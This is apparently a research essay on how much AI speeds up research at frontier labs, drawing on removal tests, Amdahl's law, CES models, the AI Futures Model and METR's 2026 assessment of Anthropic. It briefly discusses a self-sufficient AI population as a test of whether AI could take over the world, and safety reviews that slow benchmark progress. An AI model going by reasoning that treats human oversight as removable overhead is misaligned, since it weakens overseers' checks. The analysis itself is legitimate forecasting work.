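Headcount and spending are the easiest measures to collect but the hardest to interpret. A lab with better AI may hire more researchers because each now achieves more, and the share spent on computing power rises whenever chips get more expensive. Decisions and permissions are more informative about the lab as a whole because they cover the points where several teams' work comes together. In the attention method example, an AI might write all the code and run all the tests, but people would still be running the lab if they alone could decide what went into the training run.

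Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together. They consider surveys of high-stakes decisions and lists of AI permissions among the most practical starting points for companies that want to track oversight. Some of the information is sensitive, so they suggest that companies could share it confidentially with governments or auditors. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and where its computing power goes.

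### A lab where people only approve decisions

Suppose agents do all the research at a lab and people only approve or reject the large training runs. These decisions take a few hours a week, so the lab is almost fully automated when measured by hours worked. Whether it passes a removal test depends on how good the decisions are.

Suppose the lab does ten large runs a year, all equally valuable, and all ten succeed because people reject the bad proposals. If four of the ten would fail without this check, removing the people reduces the lab's progress by 40%, and the lab fails Cotra's 25% test. If only one would fail, progress falls by 10% and the lab passes. If the people approve everything, removing them saves time and the lab has reached supremacy. People work the same hours in all three cases, so measuring only hours would not distinguish them.

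Approvals that exist for safety complicate Cotra's measure. A reviewer who delays a run for a week to check whether a model is dangerous slows progress on benchmarks, so by this measure the lab does better without the reviewer, but that would be a poor reason to remove the check. Chan and colleagues propose recording how often AI-produced code and analysis are defective at different levels of human oversight, which would help show what a lab loses by reviewing less.

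### A lab that runs for a month and then stalls

Now suppose everyone leaves, and the agents carry on at 90% of the usual pace for a month before they stop. Over that month, the lab loses 10% of its usual progress and passes the 25% test. Over a year, it makes only 7.5% of its usual progress, a loss of 92.5%, and fails. The result depends on the period measured, which Cotra's definitions don't specify.

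A month-long trial is too short to show that AIs can run the lab, because they may spend it finishing experiments that people had planned. A fair trial would last long enough for the AIs to choose a training recipe, train a model with it, and use that model in their own research. Since a large training run can take three months or more, this probably means at least half a year. OpenAI's condition that a speedup last for several months guards against a similar mistake.

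The reason the lab stalled also matters, because one lab that fails the test can be much closer to automation than another. If an account expired and only an employee could renew it, the company can fix the problem in an afternoon by changing a permission. If the agents ran out of ideas worth testing, or built for weeks on a wrong result, the lab needs better AI.

The share of work done by AI can be a misleading measure of how automated a lab is. Suppose one researcher comes in for a day each month to fix whatever has gone wrong. AI does nearly all the lab's work, but without those 12 days a year, almost all of the progress would disappear.

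### A lab that keeps its lawyers and data-centre crews

A lab that fired every researcher and engineer could still employ lawyers, accountants and the crews who replace broken chips. Under Cotra's 25% test, its AI research would count as fully automated, because the test involves removing only the technical staff. Anthropic's threshold is similarly limited to replacing research scientists and engineers.

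Cotra sets separate adequacy, parity and supremacy milestones for AI production, which includes chip factories and power plants as well as data centres, and she expects these to come later than the milestones for research. Another post in Planned Obsolescence describes a much more demanding milestone, a self-sufficient AI population. If every human died, the AIs would have to be able to keep making copies of themselves indefinitely, which means repairing the power grid, mining quartz and manufacturing chips. Cotra thinks AIs will more likely than not reach this milestone within ten years. It suits her purpose of judging whether AI could take over the world, but it would be the wrong test for a takeoff driven by software, because a lab could speed up its research enormously while people still replaced the chips.

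Whether the test can safely leave out a group depends on how that group's workload changes when research speeds up. A crew that replaces failed chips has about as much to do whether the lab tries ten ideas a week or a hundred, because the work depends mostly on how many chips there are. A lawyer who must review every data purchase gets ten times the work if the lab wants ten times as many datasets. The lab may lose nothing by having a person do this job at today's pace, but at ten times the pace it has to wait for the lawyer, hire more lawyers, or have AI do the reviews too.

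## How do speedup estimates change when the lab is the unit?

Amdahl's law, the rule behind Newman's objection to *AI 2027*, also gives the simplest estimate of what automating one role does for a whole lab. Divide each activity's share of the total time by the factor by which AI speeds it up, add the results, and take the reciprocal:

speedup = 1 / Σ (share of time ÷ speed gain)

An activity that AI doesn't help has a speed gain of 1, so its whole share stays in the sum.

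A hypothetical lab needs 100 days to turn an idea into a usable result. Coding takes 40 days, choosing experiments and reading their results takes 25, and coordination and decisions take 15. For the other 20 days, everyone waits for compute. AI then speeds up the three human activities one at a time, making each 30 times faster.

| Activities AI has sped up | Days to a result | Speedup of the lab |
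|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 |
| Coding | 61 | 1.6 |
| Coding, choosing and reading experiments | 37 | 2.7 |
| All three human activities | 23 | 4.4 |
| All three, if they took no time at all | 20 | 5 |

Coordination takes the least time of the three functions, but speeding it up last makes the lab 1.6 times faster than it was just before, the same proportional gain that coding brought. Coding added 0.6 times the lab's original pace, while coordination added 1.7 times. If AI had taken over coordination first, the lab would have become only 17% faster, because the same 14.5-day saving is a much smaller part of 100 days than of 37. Automating the last function can therefore add more to the lab's pace than automating the first.

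The weak point of this calculation is that it holds the shares fixed, whereas labs reorganise. If researchers respond to automated coding by designing smaller experiments, and this halves the wait for compute, the lab with all three activities sped up needs 13 days instead of 23. It is then 7.9 times faster than at the start, well above the calculated ceiling of 5. Changes in the shares can also reduce the speedup. If a large increase in new code doubles the time people spend on coordination, automating coding makes the lab only 1.3 times faster instead of 1.6.

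### Letting one input make up for another

Economists allow for such adjustments with a production function, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs yields. The usual choice in this debate has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applies it to someone who splits the working day between code (N) and everything else (O):

output = [βN^ρ + (1 − β)O^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

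Here β is the share of time that went into coding before AI. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is near zero, extra code is almost useless without more of everything else. When σ is high, extra code can largely replace the other input. Economists call inputs complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. At exactly 1, the formula simplifies to Cobb-Douglas, in which output is N^β × O^(1 − β).

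Kwa calculates a researcher's overall speedup after they shift their hours to wherever those hours are now most valuable. When σ is 0, the result is Amdahl's law, which is the most pessimistic case of this more general rule. For a researcher who used to spend 40% of their time coding and now codes 30 times faster, the overall speedup is 1.6x if σ is 0, 2.2x if it is 0.5, and 3.9x if it is 1.

A lab can reassign its people this way, but doing so doesn't give it more chips. For the whole lab, the important elasticity is between research labour and experiment compute. The table shows how much faster research goes if the two start out equally important and only labour grows.

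| Elasticity between labour and compute | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 0.87 | 2.9 | 6.7 | 88 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |

With ten times the labour, the speedup estimates all lie between 1.8 and 3.2. Most published estimates of researcher uplift are well below ten, so experience at today's labs provides little evidence about which row is right. But the rows give very different forecasts for a lab with millions of AI workers.

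Direct evidence on the elasticity is thin. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson of Forethought discusses a figure of about 0.7 from manufacturing and lists many reasons to expect a higher one in AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate it from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute. A later paper they co-wrote, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), calls those findings inconclusive. Much depends on whether useful experiments must grow with the largest training runs. If they must, a fixed stock of chips allows fewer and fewer experiments.

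### How the AI Futures Model puts a lab together

The AI Futures Project built its December 2025 model from pieces like these. The calculation has four steps:

1. AI can do a growing share of coding tasks, and the model divides the tasks between people and AI in the best possible way. It then raises the total amount of coding labour to a power of about 0.5, because work done in parallel brings diminishing returns. A hundred times as much labour makes coding about ten times faster.
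2. Coding speed and experiment compute go into a CES function, which gives the rate at which the lab gets through experiments. The median elasticity is about 0.87, so the two are mild complements.
3. The model multiplies this rate by the average research taste of the staff, human and AI. The product is the lab's research effort.
4. Research effort makes the software more efficient, though each improvement is harder to find than the last. Better software improves AI's coding and taste, and the cycle begins again.

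Because coding and compute are complements, coding alone can speed up research only so far. The model's makers are very unsure how far. Their 90% interval for research speed with unlimited coding labour is 2 to 201 times the present pace.

This model represents the institution in two places. One is the exponent of 0.5, which covers everything that makes a large workforce less productive than its size suggests, such as duplicated work, merging code and waiting for other people's results. A hundredfold increase in coding labour makes coding ten times faster with this exponent, but would make it 25 times faster with an exponent of 0.7 and only four times faster with 0.3. The same exponent applies to people and to AI, although copies of one AI model might coordinate far better than people, or might repeat one another's mistakes. The model's developers agree that people and AI should ideally have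 different exponents.

Epoch AI describes limits on dividing up research, which are a deeper objection to this kind of exponent. The exponent assumes that each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. That may fairly summarize how labs have grown so far, but it is implausible for a workforce that grows a thousandfold.

Using the lab as the unit also matters when the model averages research taste. In the model, AI replaces the researchers whose taste is worse than its own, and the lab's taste is the mean after those replacements. Suppose five researchers have taste of 0.6, 0.8, 1, 1.3 and 2.3, for a mean of 1.2. An AI as good as the middle researcher replaces the two below and raises the mean to 1.32, a gain of 10%. An AI with a taste of 3, better than all five, replaces everyone and raises the mean to 3, a gain of 150%.

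The model averages researchers' taste, but in a real lab the best people often set the direction for everyone else, so the person with a taste of 2.3 may account for much more than a fifth of the results. If so, improving the weakest researchers would help even less than the model suggests, and surpassing the strongest would help more. The model's makers considered replacing the mean with something more realistic but ran out of time. They also don't really model how human and AI taste might complement each other, as when a person spots the one bad proposal among an AI's ten good ones.

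Some of the model's omissions are unrelated to organisation. The AI Futures Project lists shortages of data, AI's effect on chip design and production, and the possibility that a lab with abundant labour would turn to research that needs less compute. Kokotajlo also wanted to think more about delays that extra chips can't shorten, since the model treats experiment compute as the bottleneck. Lifland expects the omissions to delay the automated coder but speed up progress after it. He raised the model's estimate of the chance that superintelligence follows within three years of the automated coder from 43% to 60%.

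### What caused the delay in the forecast

With Lifland's median settings, the old model put the superhuman coder in January 2027 and the new one put it in December 2031. (A version of the old model with slower growth in time horizons gave September 2028, which is why the group describes the delay as three to five years.) The AI Futures Project traces the five years to four changes:

- about two years from a smaller effect of AI on research before the coder arrives
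- about one year from including experiment compute, since the old model had counted only labour
- about one year from slower projected growth in the leading lab's compute and staff
- about one year from updated estimates, mostly of the trend in time horizons

The largest item combines two corrections. The old model left out diminishing returns, so a lab that AI made twice as fast would improve its software at twice the rate forever. It also gave an AI halfway to the superhuman coder half of the coder's speedup on a logarithmic scale, which is about 2.2 if the multiplier rises from 1 to 5. The new model gives much smaller speedups before that milestone. About half of this second correction came from fixing a bug.

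So around three of the five years came from rethinking how AI labour and chips turn into better software, and none came from a change in what the coder needed to be able to do. The group has since moved its dates forward again, but the episode shows how much a forecast for one role can depend on assumptions about the lab around it. A lab has to use partly capable AI to build fully capable AI, so the date depends on how much the partly capable AI helps.

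### From faster researchers to a faster lab

Greenblatt proposes a shortcut from labour to the lab in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026):

speedup of software research = labour speedup^0.55 × compute growth^0.45

This is a Cobb-Douglas function in which labour matters slightly more than compute. Greenblatt defines the labour speedup as 4 if a company would be indifferent between its present AI tools and staff who worked four times faster without AI. Four times as many staff would be worth much less, because of the penalty for parallel work.

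With compute unchanged, labour has to be about 3.5 times faster to double the speed of software research, since 3.5^0.55 is about 2. Kwa uses this figure for doubling a lab's overall research progress. It is too low for doubling the pace at which models improve, because some of that improvement comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't enlarge. Greenblatt attributes about a third of AI progress to larger training runs. On that estimate, software research has to go 2.5 times faster to double overall progress, which requires labour to be 5.3 times faster. If half of progress came from training compute, as *AI 2027* assumed, labour would have to be 7.4 times faster. Greenblatt understands the AI Futures Project's model to imply about 8 times.

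The exponents matter even more. Greenblatt considers 0.3 and 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible as well, which changes the answers as follows.

| Exponent on labour | Labour speedup that doubles software research | Labour speedup that doubles overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 |

Anthropic's own estimate was higher than any of these. Its staff had reported a fourfold productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview in a survey, and the company wrote that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times more uplift than it observed. Greenblatt is very sceptical that a 40-fold labour speedup would only double progress. He suspects that Anthropic either has an unpublished model of its own or doesn't take the survey's fourfold figure literally.

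A single lab can thus have several correct speedup figures. In April 2026, Greenblatt guessed that AI made research engineering at Anthropic 1.75 times faster and its technical labour as a whole 1.55 times faster. By his formula, this made software research about 1.3 times faster and overall progress about 1.2 times faster. Reporting the engineering figure as the lab's would have exaggerated the gain about fourfold, as 75% instead of 18%. *My picture of the present in AI* similarly estimates that a 1.6-fold speedup of engineering speeds up overall progress only about 1.15-fold. Labs have better models now, but the conversion from engineering speedup to overall progress still applies.

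These figures leave out growth in compute, which also speeds up research. Kwa estimates that if a lab's compute grew eightfold over two years while its researchers became 3.5 times more productive, research would go about five times faster, even though AI labour accounted for only a doubling of the speed. A lab could therefore be moving much faster without having crossed a threshold based only on AI's contribution.

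### Smaller gains early and larger ones late

Treating the lab as the unit lowers estimates of what AI achieves while people still do part of the work, but it doesn't lower every estimate. In the invented lab, the speedup rose from 2.7 to 4.4 when AI took over the last human activity, and in the model's average of taste, most of the gain came after AI had passed the best researcher. Greenblatt and Lifland's comparison of companies in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* concerns a lab where both have already happened, and Greenblatt's best guess for that lab is a 20-fold speedup. Extending the small gains of early 2026 in a straight line would miss most of that speedup.

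The jump may not last, because removing one bottleneck exposes the next. Cunningham and colleagues show how this could happen within algorithms. Suppose a training method spends half its compute on each of two processes, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Cutting that process's compute by a factor of 100 cuts the total almost in half, but eliminating the process entirely would save hardly any more. Progress comes in what they call a growth spurt, then stalls until AI can improve the other process. Some algorithms also have little room to improve. For example, software that already gets half the possible performance out of a chip can become at most twice as efficient.

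A role milestone also doesn't capture gains from reorganisation, and a calculation with fixed shares leaves out the smaller experiments and better choice of projects that Forethought's interviewees expected. If better models bring in more revenue, the lab can buy more chips and data to improve the next models. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a separate feedback loop and note that it already operates at AI companies. It is slower than improving software, but it eases the limits on chips and data, which coding can't do.

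Treating the whole lab as the unit implies that the acceleration starts later than a coding milestone suggests and becomes steeper once AI takes over the remaining human work. It is therefore a poor reason to expect a low final speedup. How steep the acceleration becomes depends on how much of the lab's old structure the AI workers keep.

### When faster research keeps getting faster

Besides a large speedup, an intelligence explosion requires each improvement to bring the next one sooner, even though the easiest ideas are found first.

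Economists use the returns to research effort, or r, to compare the gains from extra research labour with the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling software quality doubles the lab's AI labour. The extra labour multiplies the growth rate of software quality by 2^λ, where λ measures how much research gains from more labour. The growing difficulty of finding ideas divides that rate by 2^β, where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The ratio λ/β is r. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, stays steady if r is exactly 1, and gradually slows if r is below 1.

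Chan, Winter and colleagues draw on historical estimates for three areas of AI research, whose central values of r are between 1.2 and 1.9. On average, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months and nothing else slowed progress, it would be ten times faster after about a year and a half.

The estimates of r are uncertain, and two of the three 90% intervals include values below 1. The estimates measure labour by the number of people who published papers in each area, so they describe how a field of human researchers grew over many years, not how one lab would absorb a sudden, large increase in AI workers. Compute also grew quickly over the same period. Some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from that growth, in which case the estimates overstate r for fixed compute.

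The AI Futures Project asks more narrowly whether improvements in research taste alone could keep progress accelerating, because in its model extra coding helps less and less once experiment compute becomes scarce. With the median settings, they couldn't. Each doubling of the speedup would take 20% longer than the last, which corresponds to an r of about 0.8, whereas in *AI 2027* each took about 30% less time. But the settings are uncertain enough that successive doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they do so at least as sharply as in *AI 2027*. A lab whose compute keeps growing can also have a fast takeoff even if better research taste alone can't keep progress accelerating.

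Cunningham and colleagues work out when AI progress would accelerate by itself before research is fully automated. The product of three quantities must exceed 1: the return to research, the gain in research effort from better AI, and the gain in AI capability from better algorithms. They estimate the return to research at about 1 and the gain from better algorithms at about 6.5, so the gain in research effort must be at least 0.15. This means that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale built from many benchmarks, must increase a lab's research effort by at least 15%. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

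Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9% a point, by spreading the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. They think fourfold is very likely too high, and a gain in people's productivity isn't the same as a gain in the lab's research effort. Under Greenblatt's formula, fourfold labour raises research effort only 2.1 times, or about 5% a point, so the lab was further from the threshold than the staff survey suggests. But this is an average since early 2025, when AI helped little, and the latest points probably added more. Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to keep rising and don't rule out its passing the threshold soon.

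### Can automation outrun the tasks it can't do?

Chan, Winter and colleagues argue that a few hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an intelligence explosion if automation advances quickly enough. Under Amdahl's law, the tasks that humans still do limit a lab's speedup at any moment, but that limit rises as fewer of these tasks remain.

For support, Chan and colleagues cite *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), which models software and hardware research along with the economy that pays for it. In its simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors leads to explosive growth within six years. The result holds despite bottlenecks if AI takes over tasks fast enough. Chan and colleagues call this evidence indirect, since nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or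 how much they will slow a lab. The simulation also assumes that software research is fully automated, which is in doubt for a lab, and six years is far longer than the takeoff in *AI 2027*.

Tadepalli's model is closer to the problem, because it doesn't need AI to take over every research task. With unlimited AI labour, the most research a lab could do depends on the share of tasks only people can do, here called h:

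maximum speedup = (1/h)^(1/(1 − σ))

If σ is 0, this is the ceiling from Amdahl's law, so automating 90% of tasks allows a speedup of at most 10. Tadepalli uses an elasticity of 0.61, which raises that ceiling to about 370. With the same elasticity, automating half the tasks allows a speedup of up to about 6. These ceilings are high because, in the model, all the lab's people move to the remaining tasks, where they get far more done than when they were spread over everything.

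A lab may not be able to do this. If the remaining task is to decide which changes go into the next training run, five hundred former coders can't make the decision five hundred times faster. They may slow it down, and they may lack the judgement it takes. Tadepalli makes a similar point about AI, arguing that no number of first-year students could match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. But the model assumes that human researchers are interchangeable. This makes it more convincing for work that many people can share, such as checking results, than for decisions that only a few people can make.

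In Tadepalli's estimates, a low return on efficiency is more likely to prevent acceleration than hard-to-automate tasks are. Acceleration requires two returns to exceed 1. The return on capability, which measures how fast AI takes over new tasks, is 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The return on efficiency, which measures how fast the same chips can support more AI labour, is 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The return on efficiency is the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations. These results favour Chan and colleagues' reply, but the capability figure comes from METR's time horizons, which measure success on self-contained tasks. If AI takes over coordination and high-stakes decisions more slowly than such tasks, the true figure is lower. The model also leaves out experiment compute.

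Jones and Tonetti (2026) give a more pessimistic picture in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a study of the American economy. They describe tasks as "weak links", each of which can hold back everything else. They find that if no new tasks had been automated after 1950, American private business would have had essentially no productivity growth since then. They expect automation to speed up growth, but so slowly that output in 2040 is only 4% higher than it would otherwise have been. The numbers are preliminary and rely on ChatGPT's estimates of how much of each industry has been automated. A lab can also reorganise much faster than a national economy.

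Jones and Tonetti's simulations include one future in which people always keep a small set of tasks and another in which AI eventually takes them all. Output per person is nearly the same in both for the next 75 years. Whether a bottleneck is permanent can thus make little difference for a long time, and even a temporary one can matter a great deal if it comes early. In the invented lab, the coordination that people still handle hardly matters if AI takes it over six months after the rest of the work. If AI takes it over five years after the rest, the lab spends those five years at less than three times its original pace.

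## What has happened in labs where AI writes most of the code?

By the autumn of 2026, AI was writing most of the code at several leading labs, while people still chose most of the research. The year therefore provides evidence of how much a lab gains from automating one role. Anthropic has published the most figures, and METR has examined some that the company keeps private.

### How Anthropic counts Claude's work

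In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code into the shared codebase per day as they did in 2021 to 2024. Output per person was flat for those four years, according to Anthropic. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude became able to run code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. Kwa reports that output was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026, and 8 times in the second.

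The figure is an average over everyone who wrote any code in the previous twelve months, so a few people running many agents can raise it a lot. Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines regardless of quality. The count has since risen much further. In the third quarter, code contributed per engineer was over 45 times the 2024 level, according to an October securities filing described in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026).

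Anthropic reports what share of its code Claude writes. The share had passed 80% by June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*, and was over 90% in September. The share is a poor measure of how much of a coder's job AI has taken over. Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines a day and still does, while Claude adds another 900. Claude's share is 90%, but the engineer hasn't handed over any work.

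The two September-quarter figures are also hard to reconcile. If both counted lines of code, the tenth of the code that Claude didn't write could be as much as 4.5 times an engineer's entire output in 2024. Either Claude's true share is well above 90% or the two figures count different things.

A third measure covers more than code. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which might overrate work done by similar models. It is still the most relevant of the three measures for the whole lab because it measures who leads the work rather than who types it. Any such share is hard to compare over time because, as a reader commented on Redwood Research's blog, AI changes which work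 a company does. The August and February shares therefore describe different bodies of work.

As the volume of code at Anthropic grew, reviewing it became the new bottleneck, according to Winsome Marketing's account of an Anthropic report. The company responded with an automated Claude reviewer, which catches roughly a third of bugs before they reach production. In the same account, on one fixed optimisation task, Claude made a program 3 times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person takes four to eight hours to make it about 4 times faster. In April 2026, Greenblatt guessed that AI was making Anthropic's overall progress only about 1.2 times faster.

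### From eight times the code to a faster lab

In July 2026, Kwa tried to estimate the researcher uplift from the eightfold increase in code. Kwa used the CES formula and assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. In the simplest version of the model, the uplift is then the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

The result hardly changes with how well code and other work can replace each other, because the amount of code people produce depends on both how fast they can write it and how much time they choose to spend on it. If extra code were of little use without more of everything else, researchers would spend less time coding. Coding would then have to be far faster to produce eight times as much code, and the freed hours would have gone into other work. If extra code could replace other work, researchers would code nearly all day, and a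 smaller speedup would be enough to produce the same amount of code.

| Elasticity between code and other work | Implied coding speedup per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

This stability is partly luck, because the elasticity matters least when code output has grown about 7.4 times. For the third quarter's figure of 45, the same formulas give an uplift of 3.7 if the elasticity is 0.5, 6.7 if it is 1, and 12 if it is 2. Even at eight times the code, the uplift depends on the assumption about time. It is 2.3 if researchers used to spend 40% of their time coding and 3.5 if they spent 60%.

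A bigger worry is that a line of code in 2026 may be worth less than a line in 2024. Kwa considers several reasons:

- AI may write longer code to do the same thing. In a METR trial in early 2025, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI (a 95% interval).
- AI may speed up routine code much more than the code that matters most. Allowing for this reduces the uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7.
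- People may write code that they wouldn't have bothered with before. Staff at METR have redone a project's entire statistical method to check one result.
- Researchers may spend more time on code than is useful because directing agents is fun. Developers in the same METR trial thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

If AI code is 1.83 times as long as necessary (the middle of the trial's range), useful output rose to 4.4 times the old level instead of 8. With the allowance for routine code, the uplift is then about 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more of the increase, because AI was already writing most of the code when output was 2.5 times the old level, and newer models aren't much wordier. But if code is 1.5 times as long as necessary and half of what remains is also nearly worthless, useful output rose to only 2.7 times the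 old level, and the uplift is only 1.6.

Kwa estimates an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, and notes that others at METR disagree. The true uplift could be higher, because AI helps with more than code. If it made the rest of a researcher's work just 1.3 times faster, the uplift would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

Eight times the code makes a researcher about 2.8 times as productive. With compute unchanged, Greenblatt's formula converts that uplift into a speedup of about 1.8 for the lab's software research. If a third of AI progress comes from larger training runs, the models improve perhaps 1.5 times as fast overall. This is compatible with what Anthropic wrote in April in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that AI was "well short of" doubling the company's overall progress and that the gains were mostly in carrying out engineering, not in research judgement.

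### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Kwa had to infer the lab's speed from its code. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closer to measuring it. From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and use of AI. They also held about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free for the analysis. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models.

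METR's main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied other choices in the analysis, such as the assumed spread of question difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do.

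Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but the team wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though it thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

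Outsiders can't check the most important parts of this. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, METR's reasons for attributing most of the speedup to AI, and its analysis of particular bottlenecks. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

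The interviews partly explain how faster coding could speed up other parts of research. One researcher told METR that coding up a single idea used to take a day or two, so some experiments never got done. Brinsa recounts that people now try far more of them with AI's help. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed gains of this kind when they multiplied their factors for the superhuman coder. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speedup. AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely by itself, though staff described early signs that it soon might.

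In informal Slack polls, staff estimated a much larger effect on their own work than METR found on the models. On average, they thought the best internal model made them about 12 times faster in October. By Greenblatt's formula, a true twelvefold labour speedup would make software research about 4 times faster and overall progress about 3 times faster, at the top of what METR considered plausible. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions, and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

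### What Anthropic said in August

Before METR finished, Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported the same finding to investors.

The private version, which METR could read, was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though Anthropic also considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its review of the August report, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR did agree with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July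 was low.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but it mattered because Anthropic's policy contains a threshold at 2. It also shows how a forecaster with only the public report could underestimate the lab's speed in August.

### Did AI cause the acceleration?

Several outsiders have explained the public data in other ways. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, around the time reasoning models were introduced. Labs train these models with large amounts of reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's models showed no such change then, but their progress sped up about twofold in late 2025, and this speedup looks much like OpenAI's in the public scores. Perhaps Anthropic got the gains from reasoning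 training a year later.

This would be a one-time catch-up, and AI coding agents would have little to do with it. Epoch AI had also linked the 2024 acceleration to reasoning models, and it cautioned that tasks whose answers are hard to check may not have sped up as much. METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025 is consistent with this explanation. So is the continued fast pace, since OpenAI's faster pace also lasted, at a time when agents were too weak to have caused it. A further acceleration in 2027 would be much harder to explain this way.

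Sources also disagree about the shape of the curve. The public models alone could support the view that Anthropic's scores jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise rose at the old rate. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out, and they do seem to. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by a rise at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits well. If so, the lasting acceleration is real but smaller, and some of the 1.9 comes from a single unusually large model.

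Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts the speedup but disputes that 80% of it is due to AI. METR excluded faster growth in training compute but not in experiment compute, and a lab whose researchers have become more productive has a strong reason to buy more of the latter. If labour and experiment compute grow in proportion, labour accounts for 55% of their combined gain on a logarithmic scale, using Greenblatt's exponents. Applying that share to the 80% that METR attributes to AI leaves 44% for AI's labour. Tadepalli also puts AI's share below half.

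The argument infers how Anthropic used its chips from its incentives, without a record of what it did. It also raises the question of what counts as progress due to AI. If better AI leads a lab to buy more chips for experiments, the extra progress depends on AI, but AI labour would not have produced it with the old chips. A progress multiplier that holds compute fixed excludes this progress, while a measure of how much faster the whole lab has become would include it.

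### Google DeepMind's steady pace

AI also writes most of the production code at Google DeepMind, but in October 2026 the company reported no significant speedup in its AI progress. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and the company credited this to more compute and to investment in the organisation.

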